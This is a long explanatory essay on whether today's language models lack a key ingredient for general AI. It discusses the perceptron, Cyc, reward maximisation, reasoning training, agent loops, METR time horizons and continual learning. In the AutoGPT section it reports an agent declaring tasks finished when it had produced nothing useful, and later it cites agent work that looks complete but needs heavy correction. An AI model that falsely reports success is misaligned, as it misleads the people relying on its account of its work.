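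Byrnes's argument differs from the usual "we just need X" because he expects a new method to replace current systems, rather than an addition to them. He predicts that LLMs will never be able to start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. But he thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, it would need at most about 30 person-years of further research to become far more capable than people. Training it might take no more than the graphics chip in a gaming computer. He usually says this will happen in "probably 5 to 25 years", and adds that nobody knows.

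If such a powerful method exists, it seems odd that nobody has found it, given how much money it would make. Byrnes replies that people sometimes overlook valuable ideas for a long time. His examples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, arguably the nuclear chain reaction, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more of its wood where players tend to hit the ball. He concedes that such cases are rare among technologies that could be extremely profitable.

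The chain reaction is a better comparison for Byrnes than the wheeled suitcase, because suitcases and wheels had both worked for a very long time and anyone could see what combining them would do. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction would be possible if some element gave off at least two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, but he didn't know of such an element. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and physicists soon found that it gave off enough neutrons. The first reactor ran in 1942. Szilard had in effect said "we just need X", and he was right. But he could say exactly what X had to do and why a chain reaction would follow, whereas Byrnes infers from the brain that a method exists but can't describe it.

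Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann Hypothesis, which had gone unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and said this didn't mean the proof had to be complicated. Alpöge and Claude's proof supports part of his point, since a problem from 1859 was solved quite suddenly. It fits less well with his expectation that LLMs would remain research aids like search engines, because on Alpöge's account Claude did much more than that.

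The mathematical results of 2026 also weaken one of his reasons for dismissing LLMs. He argued that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. In at least one field, they have now exceeded that limit. The results don't affect the narrower claim in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that if an LLM did learn continually, the ability would come from the program that kept retraining it, not from imitating people.

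Commenters on Byrnes's essay raised other objections. One thought that the cortex builds a predictive model of the world, roughly as an LLM does, and that LLMs lack something like the brain regions beneath the cortex. If so, AGI might be an LLM with an extra part, which is another "we just need X" argument. Another commenter cited several network designs that perform about as well as the transformer but not much better. This suggests that scale matters more than design, though the designs may also share a limitation.

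Commenters also disagreed about timing. One said that anyone who gives up on LLMs has no good reason to expect a better method within ten years, since neuroscientists have long been looking for one. Another replied that researchers can now afford to try many more ideas. In 2025, a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000.

The argument from the genome seems sound as far as it goes, but short instructions can be very hard to find. An eight-digit code for a safe is short, but a burglar would have 100 million possible codes to try.

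### Using scale in place of a missing ability

Developers might also reach AGI without finding the missing ability, if larger systems can get the same results some other way. People usually support this view with Sutton's "bitter lesson," his observation that general methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. According to Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and the belief that it must is mostly a hunch.

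One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post applied this to learning. Even if an LLM learns much less from each example than a person does, it might still become able to do the same things with enough computing power and examples.

How far this works depends on whether enough examples exist. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant needs a thousand corrected invoices to learn what the bookkeeper learns from three. For a common mistake, its developers can collect a thousand or make them up. For an arrangement that only one client uses, only three may exist. Scale can't help much there unless learning thousands of other arrangements has taught the assistant to learn new ones quickly.

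Benson-Tilsen thinks people misread the bitter lesson. The lesson is to use general methods that improve with computing power, but somebody still has to invent them. He expects further increases in scale to produce some new abilities and then level off. He doubts that a training run in 2045 using 10³⁰ operations, about 50,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would produce AGI without much better algorithms. But he can't say where the levelling off will begin, and it has not obviously begun. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that LLMs still improve with scale and that companies have little reason to switch to anything else until that stops.

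### The perceptron

People have proposed single missing ingredients since the early days of AI. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two rival schools from that period. One represented the world in symbols and wrote rules for manipulating them. The other relied on statistics and tried to imitate the brain.

The perceptron came from the second school. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, presented it in 1958. It takes a list of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, such as the brightness of each point in a picture. It multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if

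*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b* > 0,

where *b* is one more adjustable number. If it wrongly answers "no", training adds the inputs to the weights, and if it wrongly answers "yes", training subtracts them. Nobody has to tell it what to look for.

In a public demonstration, the perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty attempts. The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which had paid for the work, expected it to lead to a computer that would one day "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

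A single perceptron can't even learn the rule "one or the other, but not both". Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and bias *b*. To output "yes" when exactly one input is 1, it needs *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0. To output "no" when both are 0, it needs *b* ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, and since *b* isn't positive, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > 0. So it also outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1, which is wrong. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about such limits in 1969.

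A second layer solves the problem. One unit turns on when at least one input is on, another turns on when both are, and a third turns on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Researchers already knew that extra layers would help, but they had no good general way to train them. Backpropagation, which became the standard method, didn't catch on until the 1980s. According to Transformer, most of the field preferred hand-written rules by the time Rosenblatt died in 1971.

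Modern LLMs contain enormous numbers of units descended from Rosenblatt's. Astral Codex Ten lists five landmarks between the first neural networks and today's models: networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The list leaves out backpropagation and the chips that made large networks affordable. Nearly every leading system still uses Rosenblatt's idea, but it took more than sixty years and at least five other advances before those systems could talk, see and write as well as they do now. Anyone who had judged the idea by its results in 1970 would have rejected one of the best in the field.

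### Cyc

The rule-writers had some early successes too. *Transformer* recounts how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections, then turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Such a program could be useful, but it was limited to infections and to what the doctors could put into words.

Douglas Lenat thought these programs lacked common sense, meaning the many facts that people rarely write down because everybody knows them, such as that a mother is older than her child or that nobody can be in two cities at once. In 1984 he started a project called Cyc to enter these facts by hand in a formal language. If Cyc has the rule about mothers and the fact that Anna is Ben's mother, it can work out that Anna was born first and show how. Lenat expected that about ten years of this would give Cyc enough knowledge to read ordinary text and learn the rest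 mostly by itself.

Lenat's team worked on Cyc for decades, putting in well over a thousand person-years and entering millions of statements. Companies and government agencies used it, but it was never able to take over its own education by reading. Part of the difficulty was that everyday knowledge is full of exceptions. Birds fly, but penguins don't, and neither does a robin with a broken wing or one in a small box.

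LLMs have since learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, without anyone writing it down as rules. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored close to full marks for general knowledge but zero for memory storage. Lenat may have been right that AGI needs common sense, but LLMs now have most of it and are still not AGI.

Lenat himself came to see Cyc as one part of a larger system. Shortly before his death in 2023, he and Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc's reliable step-by-step reasoning with the fluency of LLMs.

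### "Reward is enough"

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), whose work includes some of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, made the third proposal in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesised that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel whose only reward was staying alive would have to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep an eye on other squirrels. It would need no separate goal for perception, memory or social skill, because survival requires all three. Wang's slides reviewing the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, quote its boldest conclusion, that powerful reward-maximising agents "could constitute a solution to artificial general intelligence".

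Silver and colleagues proposed a hypothesis but did not build a new system to test it. The most impressive evidence came from earlier programs such as AlphaZero, which had learned chess and Go from a reward for winning. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticized the paper for repeating it without specific evidence.

Some critics asked whether a reward can express every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) separates this question from whether pursuing reward produces intelligence. Sutton, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, had earlier suggested that any goal amounts to maximising the total of a single number. He could be right even if pursuing such a number doesn't produce intelligence. A reward for winning a chess tournament is easy to write, but a program that tries random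 moves to earn it will probably never win a game.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a patrol robot must turn the same way at every corner, whether left or right. If all-left and all-right patrols are both to earn the highest possible reward, the two turns must be equally good at each corner. A robot that mixes them will then earn just as much, even though it has broken the rule. The result doesn't rule out rewards that also take earlier turns into account, which would avoid this problem.

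*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects to reducing several goals to one number. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant can work in three ways. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for accuracy, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 for each. The bookkeeper would probably choose the third. But if the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the third method always gets 4 and one of the others always gets at least 5, so the third never wins. A designer could fix this by rewarding the lower of the two scores, which is still a single number. A goal that takes absolute priority is harder to handle, such as a rule that no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety.

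Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and even basic language. They doubt that it would prepare an agent for a change of goal, because an agent that has only observed one reward has learned nothing about what else might matter. An agent that tracks several rewards can switch between them quickly.

One reply is that evolution selects only for reproductive success and still produced people. Vamplew and colleagues grant this, but they point out that the animals it produced have many separate drives. An animal has to respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours, so different systems handle the two. Given billions of years and a planet full of organisms, selecting for one thing was evidently enough to produce intelligence, so reward is "enough" in the sense that no other goal is needed. A forecast of AGI requires it to be enough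 in a different sense, that developers could get there with the methods and computing power they are likely to have. *Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and concludes that the idea doesn't even help people study intelligence.

The hypothesis is still largely untested. Developers now use reward to train reasoning models, but those models have already learned from a huge amount of human text, so their success doesn't show what reward could do alone. Sutton is still pursuing a version of the idea at Oak Lab.

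### Early success and the path to the goal

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research for decades, thought many of its forecasts rested on the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who make this mistake assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to their final goal, so they only need to keep going. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. The predictions about the perceptron fit his description well, since they went from sorting marked cards to consciousness.

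The Bullshit Machines, a website about LLMs and their failings, applies the same criticism to current optimists, mocking people who say that LLMs can't do mathematics yet but will only get better. The optimists turned out to be right about mathematics. Steady improvement sometimes does reach the goal, and calling the inference a fallacy doesn't help identify those cases.

Optimists can also reply that AI is well past its first step. Dreyfus wrote in 2012 that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or that AI was even possible. Since then, the same broad approach has gone from recognising objects in photographs to holding conversations, writing software and proving theorems. This long series of successes on very different tasks is much better evidence than Rosenblatt's cards, and it makes Dreyfus's strongest claim very hard to defend.

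It still doesn't show that the path continues all the way to AGI. Benson-Tilsen illustrates this with search engines. When they appeared, a computer could suddenly display a good poem after a few keystrokes. Anyone who looked only at the output might have thought this was a huge advance towards AGI, but people had written the poems. He thinks forecasters make a similar mistake when they group very different abilities together as "capabilities" and extend the trend. The comparison was more persuasive before 2026, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for Claude to find. But he is right that how a system gets its results affects what we should expect from it next.

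### What three failures can tell us

The perceptron, Cyc and "Reward is enough" don't show that the next proposal will also fall short, because anyone who chooses these cases already knows how they turned out. Someone else could choose Szilard's missing element, or the human feedback that helped turn a language model into ChatGPT in 2022. In both cases, one addition was enough because people wanted something much narrower than AGI and already had most of what they needed.

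A forecast based on past cases depends heavily on which cases are counted. A standard rule of thumb, due to Laplace, estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed after *k* failures and no successes as 1/(*k* + 2). Three failures give 20%, while counting thirty abandoned proposals from the history of AI gives about 3%. The rule also treats each proposal as a fresh attempt at the same problem, but later AI systems kept what worked in earlier ones. For example, the transformer built on Rosenblatt's perceptron, which had no comparable predecessor.

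A more basic difficulty is that if AGI requires several ingredients, every one before the last will fall short, however many there are. Suppose you think AGI is equally likely to need five ingredients or fifty, and then three arrive without producing it. You would have seen the same thing in either case, so you should still think the two totals equally likely. The failures rule out totals of three or fewer, but they aren't evidence for one larger total over another. An observer of early apes would have been in a similar position after seeing many changes to the brain fail to produce farming.

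Lenat knew his subject extremely well, "Reward is enough" was written by experts in its subject, and the perceptron's backers had seen a machine learn. They all had good reasons to think their ingredient was important, but those reasons did not show how much else a complete system would need. A forecaster who relies on an expert's confidence that X is sufficient should ask what that confidence is based on.

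## Feedback: reasoning trained by reward, and agents that run in a loop

One proposed ingredient arrived recently enough that we can compare its effects with what people expected. In December 2019 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, gave a conference talk about what neural networks lacked. Using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms, he argued that they were good at System 1, the fast, intuitive thinking we use to recognise a face, but poor at System 2, the slow, deliberate thinking we use to find our way across an unfamiliar city.

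The early LLMs fitted this description. Microsoft researchers who tested GPT-4 reported in March 2023 that it could get a short sum wrong and then get it right when they asked it to show its working. They thought it had trouble planning because it produced its answer one word at a time and could not go back. In a lecture that November, Karpathy said LLMs had only System 1 and compared them to someone playing speed chess.

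LeCun made the sceptic's version of the argument in 2023. If each word has a probability *e* of taking an answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 5,000-word answer would stay on course less than 1% of the time. He concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the optimistic version of the argument in June 2024. He argued that models could think about a problem for only the equivalent of a few minutes, and that a fairly modest amount of extra training might extend this to months. He thought it plausible that this change, a few similar fixes and continued scaling would let models do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

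### AutoGPT

Other people thought LLMs mainly needed a way to act and see the results. At the end of March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, a game developer named Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed in a goal, such as comparing five brands of headphones and writing a report. The program then repeated four steps:

1. It sent GPT-4 the goal, a list of available commands, such as searching the web or saving a file, and a record of recent steps.
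2. GPT-4 replied with some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan, and one command.
3. AutoGPT carried out the command and added the result to the record.
4. It returned to the first step, unless GPT-4 had declared the job finished.

Within weeks AutoGPT was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. A similar program was called BabyAGI. GPT-4 seemed to know enough to do a lot of office work but only responded when prompted, so many people expected that running it in a loop would let it do that work on its own.

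It rarely finished long tasks. It would keep repeating the same search, break a task into ever smaller tasks, or announce success when it had produced nothing useful. GPT-4's usual context window held only about 6,000 words, so early steps soon dropped out, and every extra step cost money. The criticism in step 2 came from the same model that had made the mistake. The loop gave GPT-4 many chances to correct its errors, but it was bad at noticing them. Its training data was mostly finished text, which seldom shows someone trying one thing, failing and trying another.

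The loop is still in use. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still lists ReAct, a simple loop older than AutoGPT, among the harnesses METR chooses from. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a harness is the software around a model that manages its tools, notes and repeated steps. Like the perceptron, the loop was a better idea than its early results suggested, but it was of little use until models were capable enough to take advantage of it.

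### How reward trains a model to reason

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, and learn to do it well through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A training problem might be to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5.

1. The model makes eight attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. Six of them add the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 and answer 53. The other two notice that this counts 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 twice, subtract 6 and answer 47.
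2. A program compares each answer with the correct one, 47, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. It doesn't read the reasoning.
3. Training subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each result. The successful attempts now count for 0.75 and the failures for −0.25.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the words of the successful attempts a little more likely in that context and the words of the failures a little less likely.

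The model then repeats this process on many other problems and picks up habits such as looking for things it has counted twice, although nobody wrote a rule about that. It can also pick up bad habits, because an attempt that reaches 47 by luck earns the same reward as one with sound reasoning. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the results in step 3 are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

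The same method works for agents. If the task is to repair a program, the attempt is the whole series of commands, and the reward depends on whether the program passes its tests at the end. A model trained this way practices noticing when a repair has failed. GPT-4 had had little of that practice when AutoGPT ran it in a loop.

### What each kind of training can reach

Demski used this history to explain why he expected further progress. He had begun his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen by pointing out that GPT-1 wrote roughly like a child in elementary school and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject at once. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because the training data comes from people. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as he had first put it.

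He then described the limit that each kind of training puts on a model. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people can produce many examples of. Training on human feedback raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, since many people who couldn't write a fine poem, for instance, can pick one out. In practice the model falls short of that, because the people giving feedback are often in a hurry and the system that learns their preferences does so imperfectly. RLVR raises the limit again, because a program can confirm an answer that no person would have found.

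Demski's account implies that the third ceiling, which he did not name, is whatever a program can check. A program can often check a proof or a piece of software, but not a decision about how to run a bakery. He relied on "some amount of generalization" to extend the improvement to cases a program can't check.

He also imagined a higher limit, which he called the inductive closure of human knowledge. It adds to TJ's deductive closure whatever one could reasonably guess from it, whatever follows from those guesses, and so on. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained LLMs only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The models could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen said this showed a model attaching a label to ideas it already had, which he did not consider the important part of learning. That seems a fair description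 of the experiment, but it also fits much of human learning.

These ceilings are upper limits on what a method could achieve, but we can't use them to predict how close a model will get or how long anyone will take to find the next method.

### The scores that followed

In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public with no training solved each puzzle. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

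Both of these are reasoning models, so the rise shows how much such models improved when they already had reasoning, not the effect of adding reasoning to a system that had none. The later score probably also reflects some preparation, because developers can generate practice puzzles of the same kind.

METR's measure, the time horizon, is harder to prepare for because it covers many kinds of task. METR has skilled people do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success. The curve has roughly the form

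*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures difficulty, and has little to do with how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but had too few longer tasks to be more exact. For an 80% chance of success, the horizon was about 3 hours. In November 2026, METR published results from a larger set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

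The exact figures depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. But no plausible choice of tasks would eliminate the rise from minutes to days.

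### How much of this came from reward

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox credits reasoning models with the faster growth in time horizons. They probably account for a large share of it, but developers were also making models bigger, collecting better data and giving models more tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes the gains to reasoning, tool use and greater reliability together. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR also slightly modified its usual harness for o1, the model for which it would be most useful to isolate the effect of reasoning.

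The Chinese company DeepSeek came closest to a controlled comparison in January 2025. It took a finished base model and applied RLVR to it without first showing it any worked solutions. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers, the average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's size and the text it had learned from stayed the same, so neither can explain the gain. This is strong evidence that reward matters a great deal for mathematics, but it doesn't show how much reward contributed to progress in other work.

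There is also some doubt about what the training adds. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after RLVR, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with hundreds, the original models caught up and often solved more problems. So reward seemed mainly to make the models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a model for much longer and found that it solved some problems the original never did. The proofs of 2026 also make it hard to believe that reward only refines what a model has copied, although those models relied on much else besides RLVR.

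Harnesses can be tested separately, because anyone with access to a model can put new software around it. In late 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, listed 37.6% as the best score on ARC-AGI-2 by a commercial model on its own. A system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%, while the same model by itself scored about 31%. The system had the model propose a solution, tried it on the example grids, reported what was wrong and asked again. This is close to AutoGPT's loop. It works here because every puzzle comes with examples that can show a solution is wrong, so the system doesn't have to rely only on the model to check its own work. The loop raised the cost from less than $1 a puzzle to around $30.

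In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026), researchers instead removed the visible reasoning by telling the model to give its final answer immediately. GPT-6 Astra solved 55% of their ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while GPT-5.5 had solved 1% under roughly similar conditions. A large part of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on writing out the steps. It may still come from RLVR, since a model that practises careful reasoning in words might also get better at reasoning without them. The gain was much smaller on sudoku, where the score rose from 25% to 31%.

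The same researchers found that Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to almost 90% when they added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the question. The numbers contain no hints, but the network does some computation for every word it reads, so it does more computation when the question is longer. Some of what we call reasoning may be extra computation of this kind.

### Where the gains are smaller

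METR's November tests included work that calls for judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff marked the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. The two findings about test design are hard to reconcile unless models could clear the bar without producing useful designs. Either way, the models are improving at this kind of work but are still poor at it.

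TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. These internal OpenAI figures don't fit very well with the idea that models are good at whatever a program can check and bad at everything else. Infrastructure is mostly code, which a program can test, while a program can check hardly anything about a good memo. The infrastructure tasks may simply have been harder. Or the tests may cover only part of what a large company needs from its code and miss, for example, whether it fits in with everything else the company's engineers have built.

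OpenAI's figures are also much lower than METR's would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by October its agents could complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's tasks, the best models succeed about half the time at work that would take a person a week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the figures from real work are the ones that matter, and that the gap between them and the forecasts is widening.

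Part of the gap comes from the way METR measures. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and the people whose times set the task lengths are new to them. METR says that someone who already knew the project would be faster, so a "two-hour" task may take an experienced employee much less than two hours. The models it tests also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result and not just whether it passes the tests. Naam is right that nobody should read a week on METR's chart as a week of an employee's job. But the success rate inside OpenAI doubled in seven months, which suggests that the progress isn't limited to benchmarks.

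Reliability is a separate weakness. A 50% horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its limit, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer would have to know in advance which were which. Extending the curve from METR's two figures for Mythos Preview, 16 hours and 3 hours, suggests a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about four minutes. This is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish a 99% figure. Measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would ruin it. But it shows why a model that can sometimes do two days' work may still need somebody to check a small job. TechRadar's account of OpenAI's agents mentions work that looks complete but needs heavy correction.

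RLVR also does little for sample efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from a few examples. An attempt may run to thousands of words, but the training uses only whether the answer was right. If the model succeeds one time in ten, that result carries on average about half a bit of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". The bookkeeper in the earlier example learns far more from one corrected invoice, because she can see which line was wrong and usually guess why.

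RLVR doesn't provide continual learning either. The model's weights stay fixed after release, so an agent that corrects a mistake on Monday may have to work out the same correction again on Tuesday, unless the harness saves a note.

### Two ways to read the result

People who said in 2019 or 2024 that LLMs needed slow, deliberate reasoning were right, and it came quickly. Sceptics such as LeCun were less accurate. His formula assumes that a model can't recover from a wrong word, but a reasoning model can write a wrong step and then correct it. The leading models still produce their answers a piece at a time, so fixing this fault did not require the major redesign he thought necessary. As with arithmetic and the calculator, people correctly identified a weakness but overestimated how hard it would be to work around.

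The success was still less than the strongest version of the argument promised. Models can now reason and act in a loop, but people who build and study them still list continual learning, reliability and judgement as missing. Hassabis produced his list in January 2026, when reasoning models were more than a year old. The nine ingredients Benson-Tilsen had collected in 2023 included neither deliberate reasoning nor agent loops. That list left out the addition that made the most difference over the next three years, which is a reason to doubt that today's lists are complete.

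Some people think AGI may already be here. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and date AGI to about then, and that "it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections from outside researchers, including ARC Prize, which tested Astra on its newer set of interactive puzzles and said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. Demski had already been calling the LLMs of 2025 AGI, but he meant only that they were quite general, and he used another term for the systems that worried him.

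Brockman has an obvious interest in the claim, and he made it tentatively. Even if he is right, it would be hard to credit a single ingredient, because in the two years between o1 and Astra, OpenAI changed the models, data, tools and harnesses as well as the training by reward.

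## Memory and continual learning

LLMs gained deliberate reasoning less than five years after Bengio said neural networks lacked it. Continual learning is taking much longer. Researchers have worked on it for decades, and by 2025 many people thought its absence was LLMs' main limitation.

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his podcast, and he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors got much better over time because they noticed what his audience liked and adjusted their work. A model could learn from him only through written instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at her first mistake and giving notes on what went wrong to the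 next pupil, who has never played.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added the example of a biologist who decides whether a dot on a microscope slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a network could easily learn to do this. Patel pointed out that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that most jobs involve a hundred such small judgements a day. It isn't worth building a training programme for each judgement.

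People at Anthropic were more hopeful. Transformer quotes Amodei as saying in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas then predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026.

At the end of 2026 that prediction looks wrong, at least if "satisfying" means that an agent learns a job the way an employee does. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) states that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments and keep making the same errors. But Douglas's prediction, as quoted, didn't include a test, so someone content with long inputs and well-kept notes could say he was roughly right.

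### How new training erases old

Developers can't simply keep training a model after release, because training a network on something new can make it abruptly lose what it learned before. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. According to Transformer, it still happens in LLMs, and there is some evidence that larger ones forget more.

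A network with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose we use one to decide whether to charge sales tax on an invoice. The first input, *x*₁, is 1 if the invoice is for goods, and the second, *x*₂, is 1 if the customer is in the same country. The output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where 1 means "charge tax" and 0 means "don't". Both weights start at zero.

1. The network trains on domestic sales of goods. Both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 1, so each correction raises both weights equally, until each is 0.5 and the output is 1.
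2. It then trains only on exports of goods. Now *x*₁ is 1, *x*₂ is 0 and the right answer is 0. Training lowers *w*₁ to 0 and leaves *w*₂ alone, because *w*₂ has no effect on these invoices.
3. A domestic sale comes in again. The output is 0.5, so the network no longer knows whether to charge tax.

Weights of 0 and 1 would have given the right answer in both cases, so the network could have stored both lessons. It lost the first because the second round of training included no domestic sales. An LLM has billions of weights, but each one also contributes to many skills.

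The oldest remedy is replay, or mixing old examples in with the new ones. If the network in the example alternated between domestic sales and exports, its weights would move towards 0 and 1. Another remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task. If the penalty counts as much as the error on the new task, *w*₁ settles at 0.25, and the network outputs 0.75 for domestic sales and 0.25 for exports. Both outputs are closer to the right answer than to the wrong one, but neither is exact. With a stronger penalty, the network would retain more of the old task and learn less of the new one. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the trade-off between stability and plasticity, and most methods in the field try to improve it.

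Their survey reports mixed results for language models. In one set of experiments, researchers replayed a small share of the original data and carefully restarted the training schedule. Models with 405 million and 10 billion weights then learned from large new collections of text and lost almost nothing they had learned before. But a company does this kind of training in bulk and needs its old data to do it. When other researchers fine-tuned models on one set of instructions after another, the models got worse at reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge. Among models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost more.

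Some of this forgetting is less serious than it looks. Hou and colleagues cite work showing that a model may keep the knowledge and only stop applying it to the old task. Freezing the lowest layers of the network largely prevented this problem. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than training on other people's examples, probably because the model trains on its own attempts, which keeps it closer to its existing behaviour. Since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, they may find continual training easier than the older experiments suggest.

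### Ways round frozen weights

The simplest way to give a model new experience is to put it in the input. Patel saw this in-context learning when he wrote essays with an LLM. Its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote one and told the model what he had done, and its next suggestions were good. By the end of the session, the model had lost what it had learned.

Context windows have become very long. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about two million tokens, or pieces of words, which Transformer equates to 25 novels. Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that models are very good at learning within a window of a million tokens, and that running costs are the only obstacle to longer ones. Those costs rise steeply because a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples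 that part of the work. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports that performance can also drop sharply as the input grows, even within the length a model officially supports.

A million tokens is about 750,000 words. An employee who reads, hears and says 30,000 words a day would get through that many in 25 days. An agent that works for longer must drop part of its record. Many harnesses therefore use compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

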